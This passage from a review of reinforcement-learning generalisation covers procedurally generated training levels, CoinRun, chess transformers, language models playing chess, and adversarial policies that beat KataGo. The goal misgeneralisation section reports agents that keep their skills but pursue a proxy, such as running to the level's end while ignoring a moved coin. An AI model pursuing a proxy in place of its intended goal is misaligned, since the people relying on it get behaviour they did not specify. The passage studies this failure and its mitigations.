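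*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) deals with this by scoring agents on the goals in the games' manuals as well as on points. Researchers could then see in the original game that an agent never rescues anyone, without needing a changed version to expose it.

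## Training on many versions of a game

Most of the agents that failed on altered games had trained on a single version. They may have failed because of deep reinforcement learning itself or because their training games varied so little. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the learning method the same and training the agent on more versions of the game.

### What a single game leaves open

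In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and earns a point by reaching a coin that is always in the top-right corner. One policy heads for the coin wherever it is. Another heads for the top-right corner whether or not the coin is there. A third has memorised a move for each square on one route (right, right, up, up) and moves at random anywhere else. If all three take the same route in training, they get the same score.

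| Policy | Normal game | Coin in the top-left corner | Agent starts in the top-left corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the coin | reaches the coin | reaches the coin | reaches the coin |
| Heads for the top-right corner | reaches the coin | misses it | reaches the coin |
| Memorised route | reaches the coin | misses it | wanders until it finds the route |

The same holds in any game. Two policies that act alike in every state they visit will play the same games, so their expected return J is the same:

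$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi'(a \mid s)\ \text{for every visited } s \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; J(\pi) = J(\pi')$$

The agent's behaviour in states outside its route has no effect on the reward. In the small grid, the agent and the coin can occupy 72 pairs of squares, and the route passes through only four of them. With four possible actions in each of the other 68 states, about 9 × 10⁴⁰ policies earn the same reward.

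Random exploration helps a little because it takes the agent to the squares off the route. But it never moves the coin, so the agent cannot experience 64 states however long it trains. These correspond to the unreachable states in which Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent did worst.

Training doesn't select among these policies at random. The network uses the same weights for new images as for familiar ones, so its behavior in a new state depends on its structure and the training procedure as well as on the games it was trained on. The argument therefore shows that an agent with a perfect training score can fail elsewhere, but not how often it will.

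### Not knowing which game it is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, ask how an agent should act when its training fits several possible games. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, it would have done better to peek, even though peeking was the worse choice in every zoo it trained in.

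To put this formally, let D be everything the agent experienced in training and P(M | D) the probability that the true game is M, given that experience. Each test episode works as if someone secretly drew a game M from this distribution. The agent sees the current state but not which game it is in, so its problem is partially observed even when the screen shows everything that happens. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP (a partially observed Markov decision process that arises from lack of knowledge). The expected return in testing is then an average over the possible games:

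$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to label pictures of clothing. It lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. When the trained network mislabeled a new picture, it kept repeating the same wrong guess, because the picture had not changed. A version that ruled out each failed guess had the same score in training and did better on new pictures.

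Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that an agent gives one label a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, and that an episode ends after 100 guesses. Always repeating the likelier label costs 40 points on average, while crossing out failed guesses costs only 0.4. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs:

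$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(a \mid x, D)}$$

Here that means choosing the two labels about 55 and 45 per cent of the time, with an average loss of just under one point.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy optimal in one possible game can do arbitrarily badly on average across all the possible games, and that adding a standard amount of randomness doesn't always help. Their account would explain why Tosch and colleagues' Breakout agent kept hitting the ball straight up and down. If the agent rarely got stuck in training, it had little reason to learn how to get unstuck.

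However, the theory requires a correct prior belief about which games are possible. An agent that plans for different mazes has no reason to prepare for a Pong opponent that freezes, unless its designers included that possibility.

### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much variety an agent needs in training. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a random number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of levels of different sizes, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They used a small network like DQN's and a deeper one from IMPALA.

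| Training levels | Small network, training levels solved | Small network, new levels solved | Deeper network, training levels solved | Deeper network, new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
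| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of the new ones. After training on 16,000, the difference nearly disappeared. PPO can therefore learn a policy that works on new levels by training on enough levels. The network matters too, since the deeper one did better on new levels after training on 4,000 levels than the small one did after training on an unlimited number.

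The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. The gap had almost closed at 6,400 training levels. In random mazes where the agent sees only its surroundings, almost closing the gap took about 64,000 levels.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed up to 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In many of the games, a larger training set eventually improved even the score on the training levels. Memorising thousands of levels is hard, and a skill that works on one level helps on others.

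They also imitated the way agents train on Atari. The agent always started at the same level and played the rest in a fixed order, moving on only when it finished each one. In most games it became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, almost nothing it had learned carried over. Since the games and the learning algorithm were otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that training on a fixed sequence causes much of the brittleness.

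Ghosh and colleagues also tested their theory on Procgen. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random samples of the levels and penalises them for disagreeing. The final policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. After training on 200 levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not. An agent can thus learn more from a small set of levels if its training allows for uncertainty, although four policies only crudely represent all the possible games.

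### XLand and its adaptive agent

All CoinRun levels have the same goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) varied the goals as well. Goals in its 3D world, XLand, consist of simple relations such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. In hide and seek, for example, one player is rewarded for seeing the other, who is rewarded for staying out of sight. The agent receives its goal as an input, which DQN could not do.

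The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Without further training, it could play Capture the Flag, which the researchers had excluded from those games. It earned some reward on 95 per cent of the test tasks and on every one that people could solve. This standard is low, because an agent meets it by satisfying the goal for a single moment in a two-minute game. On a set of hand-designed tasks, its average return was at least 65 per cent of the best possible.

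Reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks failed to train this agent, because most of the tasks were either too easy or too hard to learn from. The training program therefore kept selecting tasks that the agent could partly solve at that stage.

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, can also learn during a test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes tasks with hidden rules, such as two objects vanishing when they touch and a new one appearing. The agent gets several attempts at each task. Its network weights stay fixed, but it remembers earlier attempts and their rewards. This is close to what Ghosh and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds, because the agent can use its memory to work out which game it is in.

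AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as people did, though the people reported delays in the controls that may have lowered their scores. Agents that trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents that trained on 200 million, especially with the larger network.

Even so, AdA failed some tasks that people could do. One required the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare among XLand's billions of tasks.

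### The moved coin

An agent can also fail without losing any of its skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, more than enough for it to handle new ones. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

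The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its capabilities but pursues something other than the reward. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. Formally, they compare how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's path τ. One is a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward R, and the other a mixture of simple rules d that don't aim at anything:

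$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

η is the prior weight of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low but p_agt is greater than p_dev on average. In a 20-by-20 grid, this test correctly separated paths to the goal's old position from paths of a policy that was lost when off its memorised route. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games.

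The CoinRun score alone does not show whether the agent was seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the standard agent was probably collecting most of its coins in passing.

In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the network's value output, which estimates the return, was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The network's choice of actions and its value output thus relied on different substitutes for the coin.

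Some tests have no clearly right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward in training had never separated colour from shape, so a person might reasonably choose either. In CoinRun, people would probably do better than the agent because they know from other games that coins are worth collecting, but the researchers did not test any people.

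Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and a higher share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent needed more variety. Its cheese was always in the top-right corner at first. When they placed the cheese at random within a larger region around that corner, the agent kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

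Training on 100,000 different levels did not teach the agent about coins, but moving the coin in a small share of levels did. It is hard to know which cases to add. The training program can look for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that always runs right has high regret on levels where the coin is somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that this method made such rare levels more common in training and in some cases reduced the problem. The method can only work if the level generator sometimes moves the coin.

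The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on two goals in succession. When the goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than did agents whose goals had nothing in common. Agents with the same final task can therefore have different preferences, depending on what they learned earlier.

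### Agents for many video games

Recent agents train on many commercial games instead of many levels of one game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns against confusing the use of one learning algorithm across games, the use of one network across games, and success on an unseen game. DQN used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer used one network for 41 Atari games, but its test on five other games allowed further training on them.

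NitroGen learned by imitating people in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. *NitroGen* (2026) reports success rates on unseen games up to 52 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch. This shows that experience with other games helps, but a model trained from scratch must have practised the new game, so the comparison does not test zero-shot play.

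Other results come from zero-shot tests. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes a model that learned two or three browser games from rule-based programs and then tried two new ones. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts in one new game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the alternatives reached at most 19 and 12. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) presents SCRIPT2PLAY, a language model that can read images, further trained on 150 hours of computer-generated play in Minecraft and Roblox. It outperformed agents that had learned from thousands of hours of human play, including on games outside its training.

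Many of these agents learn by imitation and start with knowledge from text and pictures, so their results can't show what reinforcement learning would achieve with the same variety in training. The tests also measure success on new games rather than brittleness on familiar ones.

### Unfamiliar positions in chess

In chess, knowing the rules can be tested separately from playing well. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to imitate Stockfish's moves in more than 500 million positions. The network does no search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move. The researchers removed every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data and used positions like these as tests.

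| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The network's low agreement with Stockfish in Chess960 is partly harmless, because many opening moves are about equally good. Its choice was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8 per cent of the time. The puzzles are a better test because they usually have a single good move, and the network did only slightly worse on them.

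Whole games were harder for the network, and how brittle it looked depended partly on its opponents. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in normal chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a version of Stockfish made for chess variants. But on the chess site Lichess, its ratings in normal chess and Chess960 were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, rely on familiar openings and lose that advantage in Chess960, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both games.

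Language models did much worse at following the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave them 500 well-known positions, 500 reached by ten random moves from each side, and 500 with pieces scattered at random. The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The table shows how often two of the models gave an illegal move.

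| Model | Well-known positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in all three sets, so a player who had fully learned them should not break them more often on an unfamiliar board. However, some of the errors were only in notation, because Pleiss and colleagues counted badly written moves as illegal. These moves made up 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers. The researchers also ran both models at their lowest reasoning settings.

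More reasoning helped considerably, reducing GPT-5's average loss per move by 77 per cent in well-known positions and 65 per cent with scattered pieces. Pleiss and colleagues infer from the smaller relative gain with scattered pieces that reasoning mainly makes better use of memorised material. But the absolute gain was largest in those positions, so this reading is doubtful. The study had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

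Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, which learned by self-play like AlphaZero and searched for two seconds per position. It never made an illegal move, but its search considers only legal ones, so the quality of its moves is more informative. Its average loss per move was 0.04 pawns in its best set of positions and 0.54 in its worst, while GPT-5 with extra reasoning lost about 3 pawns per move when the pieces were scattered.

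One kind of chess player was trained by imitation, one on text and one by self-play. Only Leela, the self-play program, used search, so these studies can't show which difference matters most. Leela's results show that a self-play program can handle many positions unlike those in its own games. But the positions were random, and nobody had looked for ones it misjudges.

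## Opponents trained to defeat Go programs

A Go program can handle thousands of random positions and still misjudge a rare kind that nobody thought to test. Finding such positions by hand is slow, so some researchers train a second program to find them. This program, the adversary, learns only to beat one fixed opponent, the victim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo. The adversaries won nearly every game against it, even though beginners can beat the adversaries.

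### How the adversary learns

In ordinary self-play, one network learns from both sides of each game. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. The adversary learned only from the turns where it had to move, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. In the game, it could only place stones or pass, like any player. During its search, it could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone can with a published program, but it had no access to the weights.

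At its own turns, the adversary searches much as KataGo does. An ordinary search would also use its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense only if both players think alike. The adversary's search draws each reply from the victim's policy output instead:

$$a \sim \pi_{\text{victim}}(a \mid s)$$

The adversary therefore rates a move highly if it wins against KataGo's likely reply, even if it loses to the correct one. The prediction is exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. A slower variant runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search.

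The adversary started with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's. It would have lost every early game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues trained it against increasingly strong versions. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one. It moved on to a stronger network once it won more than half its games. After it could beat the strongest network playing without search, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. At this stage, the adversary had to win three quarters of its games to move on.

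### Winning with a pass

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9 per cent) against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. In this setting KataGo takes its moves straight from the policy output, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional. Training the adversary took about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

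The adversary claims one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. These stones would be captured if play went on. KataGo is far ahead by normal standards and passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

Two human players would remove the stray stones, and KataGo would win easily. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules the stones stay, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. KataGo therefore loses most of its territory, while the adversary keeps its whole corner. The rules in these matches did remove some stray stones automatically, but only those inside groups that the opponent could not capture even if the groups' owner kept passing. KataGo passed before making its groups that safe.

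Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional settings for playing people under human rules, although some observers thought it passed because it was following human custom. The network receives the scoring rules as an input, and the rules used in these games were at least as common in its training as any others. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it did not pass. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points after its last move, when it was one move away from losing by 86.3.

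KataGo made a real mistake under rules it had trained on, but a little search nearly eliminates it. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won about 15 per cent of games. A slower variant of the adversary's search raised its win rate to 88 per cent, but this fell to 8 per cent when KataGo used 16 visits. The trick therefore exploits a weakness of the network without search, and nobody would normally use KataGo that way for serious play.

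Wang and colleagues also stopped the attack with a simple ban, which kept KataGo from passing until the only legal moves left were inside its own completely safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The ban made KataGo only slightly weaker in normal play, where the defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the undefended one at 2,048 visits. But it caused a problem in seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, because the defended KataGo couldn't pass there even though passing is often the right choice.

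### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the defended KataGo and got an adversary with a completely different strategy. This adversary gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a chain of stones that closes into a ring, and then captures the whole ring. An expert player on the team described in detail one game in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 search visits per move.

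White's first moves are poor. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90 per cent before move 10, and a strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage. At move 20, White starts a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board, and Black surrounds it. The group has no room for two eyes and looks dead. Elsewhere, White plays mostly near the edges and leaves the centre to Black.

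From move 74, White plays around the outside of the black stones that enclose the dead group. Black's stones connect into a ring, with white stones inside it and a growing white wall outside. The encirclement takes more than a hundred moves. Black answers few of White's moves directly, perhaps because it is already strong in that area and the network rates other moves higher.

The ring is in danger because it doesn't have two eyes and White is closing off its connections to the rest of Black's stones. Its liberties are the empty points along its inner and outer edges. Black could still capture some of the surrounding stones or link the ring to a safe group. Either would win the game, because Black is far ahead on the rest of the board. But Black plays elsewhere, and at move 189 White cuts off the last escape. White can then fill the remaining liberties one at a time, capturing the entire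 ring and freeing the white stones inside it. Black plays on for another 109 moves with no chance of winning.

The expert thought that any player at KataGo's normal level would find the saving moves trivial, and that even someone who had played for a few months might see them. This is one person's judgement, but it is easy to believe when a single ordinary connecting move would save the group.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested why the network misjudges rings. It has to count a group's liberties by passing information from point to point through its layers. In an open chain, the information stops at the end, but in a ring it can return to where it started, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those liberties. A hypothetical ring with 5 liberties might therefore look like a safe group with 10 or 15. KataGo's inputs do mark stones with three liberties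 or fewer, but that warning often comes too late to save the ring.

The adversary developed this strategy gradually. Midway through training, it attacked large groups of any shape by surrounding them with kos and single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. That worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Later it mainly targeted ring-shaped groups, and near the end of training its traps took more moves to complete, which made them harder for a search to detect. The attack also needs space; the adversary never won on boards smaller than 12 by 12.

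### The effect of more search

In these tests, the adversary used 600 visits per move. The ring attack worked with and without the passing ban.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing ban | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

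Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman with more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82 and 72 per cent could be due to chance, and the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly lie between about 58 and 84 per cent. But the adversary clearly wins less often at ten million visits than at 4,096, so more search does help KataGo.

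Training this adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a V100, roughly 14 per cent of KataGo's total. It played fewer than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo did in training, but each game took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching heavily. A version trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computing won 94 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. That is still a lot of computing, but many users of KataGo would not need to repeat the training, since the game records are public.

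A made-up example shows how a search can examine thousands of positions and miss the danger. Suppose KataGo is considering a move away from the ring, and its search has to predict White's reply. White can make an ordinary move or close the trap. The network considers the ring safe, so it gives the trap a very low probability and expects White to lose in either case. Using the PUCT formula with k = 1.1, and ignoring all other replies, the search would divide 10,000 visits like this:

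| White's reply | Probability from the network | White's estimated chance of winning | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0.90 | 0.010 | about 9,993 |
| Closing the trap | 0.001 | 0.005 | about 7 |

After six visits, the trap's score is 0.005 + 1.1 × 0.001 × 100/7, or about 0.021. The ordinary move scores 0.010 + 1.1 × 0.90 × 100/9,995, or about 0.020, so the search visits the trap once more. That visit lowers the trap's score to 0.019, and the search returns to the ordinary move.

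The network rates these positions as lost for White until the capture is close. If it recognised the trap earlier, a single visit would be enough, because it would return a high chance of winning for White and the search would immediately give the trap more visits. Seven visits can reach at most seven positions deep, but in games that the adversary won against ten million visits, the ring was captured 8.4 moves on average after KataGo's last chance. With ten million visits at this point in the example, the trap would get about 650. That may not be enough, because the search again gives the trap only a small share of the visits at each later move.

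Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would help KataGo find winning moves in games it had lost. Their expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found its last chance to win in each. With 50,000 visits, KataGo ranked a correct move first in five of the ten positions, and with 500,000 in eight. The team then gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. These small samples come only from games KataGo had already lost, so they are weak evidence of how often a billion visits would fail in general, but they show that even an enormous search can miss a move a person would find easily.

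Fixing one mistake may depend more on the network than on the search. KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions, and the results are a better test of whether the weakness can be repaired.

### Inside the victim's network

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 99 per cent, and it often collapses only one move before the ring is captured. Wang and colleagues measured the error of these predictions with a standard penalty, −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the actual result. The penalty is 0.69 for a prediction of 50 per cent, and 4.6 for a player that is 99 per cent sure of winning and loses. In games the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty stayed high until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

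To test whether the ring itself was responsible, the team compared pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone opened the ring but did not change which groups were dead, who was winning or what the best moves were. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

They then compared the network's internal activity in the two positions. Layer 26 of about 40 has 256 channels, each with one value for every point on the board. Two or three of those channels differed across the entire board, and no earlier layer had a comparable difference. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a version that had trained on ring positions. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe for other reasons, and it disappeared when the ring was already open in both positions.

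This supports the idea that KataGo treats closed rings in a special and mistaken way. But Wang and colleagues examined only four pairs of positions and did not change the channels to see whether KataGo's moves would improve. The error may begin in an earlier layer and become obvious only at layer 26.

### Other programs and human attackers

The trained adversary did much worse against other strong Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). Wang and colleagues gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits and ELF 80,000, which should make both superhuman. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it planned for moves that its opponents didn't play. Any wins are notable for a program with so little general skill, but these results alone would suggest that the attack was mainly a problem for KataGo.

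Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, showed that the weakness is much more widespread. He studied the adversary's games, learned the strategy and played it without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits per move. On the online server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo program run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. He also won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, although a human professional with nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent.

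In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had a small group inside a ring of black stones by move 38. By move 141 he had surrounded the ring, although his wall had many gaps through which the program could have escaped. The program didn't use them, and it resigned after losing the ring at move 227. Other players have since used the strategy against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Pelrine won with a plan that he could explain, adapt during a game and use against several programs. His wins rule out the possibility that the Go adversary had only found a fragile pattern of stones, similar to the tiny pixel changes calculated to fool a particular Atari network. A person could hardly reproduce such a pattern from general understanding, and it would probably fail when the program chose different moves. The programs Pelrine beat share a weakness in judging rings of stones, although a searching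 adversary trained on one of them can't easily exploit the others.

Wang and colleagues also describe a handmade position that does not involve rings. Black can win simply by connecting two black groups whenever White plays between them, but has to keep doing this for a long time, and one mistake loses the game. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40 per cent of the games. The position would not come up in a normal game, but the result suggests that KataGo has other weaknesses besides rings.

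### An adversary that loses to beginners

The adversary generally plays Go badly. A beginner on the team beat the ring-building version by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and beat the passing version easily. The team also let the public play the ring-building version on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and finished with a novice's rank of about 17 kyu.

These results are non-transitive, like rock, paper, scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and beginners beat the adversary. Ordinary ratings cannot describe this. The Elo system, used in chess and Go, gives each player a single number R and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference:

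$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If the adversary wins 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo, the Elo formula puts it about 620 points above KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time. The adversary would then be rated above 5,100, and no novice could beat it.

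Non-transitivity distinguishes an exploit from better play. A stronger Go program could beat KataGo without showing that KataGo was brittle. This adversary loses to beginners, which shows that it beats KataGo only by causing a specific mistake. The beginners' games also show that people do well against the same opponent, a comparison that many of the Atari experiments lacked.

The comparison isn't quite equal. The adversary trained for about a million games against a fixed version of KataGo, while people on KGS faced an adversary that hadn't been trained against them and whose search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. No program can practise a million games against a human professional who never changes, so we don't know what it might learn to exploit in people. Human players would also learn from falling into a trap, whereas KataGo's weights stay fixed, so it will fall into the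 same trap in the next game. Still, beginners beat the ring attack simply because they see that a surrounded group needs help.

Researchers describe how open a policy π is to this kind of attack by its exploitability. It is the most that any opponent π′ could score against it, minus the score v* that perfect play by both sides would give:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

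Here u is the opponent's expected score, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If players take each colour equally often, perfect players would each win half their games, so v* is 0.5 and the highest possible exploitability is also 0.5. The opponent's 95.7 per cent win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.457. The exact value is impossible to calculate in Go because nobody can check every possible opponent.

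Timbers and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at about the same time and tested it on a copy of AlphaZero. Their attacking program also used the victim's policy during its search and faced victims with gradually more search. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90 per cent of games against the copy without search and 65 per cent against the copy with 800 visits, which would make the exploitability at least 0.40 and 0.15 respectively. The copy's strength is uncertain because it had not played any person or publicly available program of known strength comparable to KataGo. Wang and colleagues' estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 human players to slightly above the best, depending on the comparison used. The KataGo study is therefore stronger evidence that superhuman programs have this problem, but the attack's success against the AlphaZero copy makes it less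 likely that KataGo's particular design is the cause.

In theory, certain idealised forms of self-play eventually reach a policy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself without reaching one. A copy of KataGo would have been unlikely to attack a ring of stones, because its network also rated rings as safe.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, tried to beat KataGo by playing good Go and won two games out of three. KataGo gave him a two-stone handicap in every game, which several headlines left out.

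| Game | Handicap for Shin Jin-seo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | two stones | KataGo won when he resigned after 245 moves |
| 19 July | two stones | he won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | two stones | he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves |

The result of the first game comes from 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) confirms that the two-stone handicap from the first game also applied in the second, and values it at about 17 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) confirms the same handicap for the third game and puts Shin Jin-seo's starting lead at 18.5 points, with a 99 per cent chance of winning.

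He also had much more time, with five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

Shin Jin-seo was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Other coverage was less careful. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, mentions the handicap in a photo caption but not in the headline. The headline of 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) also omits it and calls the result a "human victory" over a Go god. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* opens by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, on 21 July, but he had already won on 19 July, and Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier without any handicap.

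Shin Jin-seo planned to protect his lead. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated opening that settles a large part of the board early. Go programs used to play some variations of it badly, and KataGo's developers had added many of them to its training, but the reports say he chose it to leave KataGo less room to catch up, rather than to look for a bug. He nearly lost control in the middle of that game. The third game was calmer, and both players mostly built territory.

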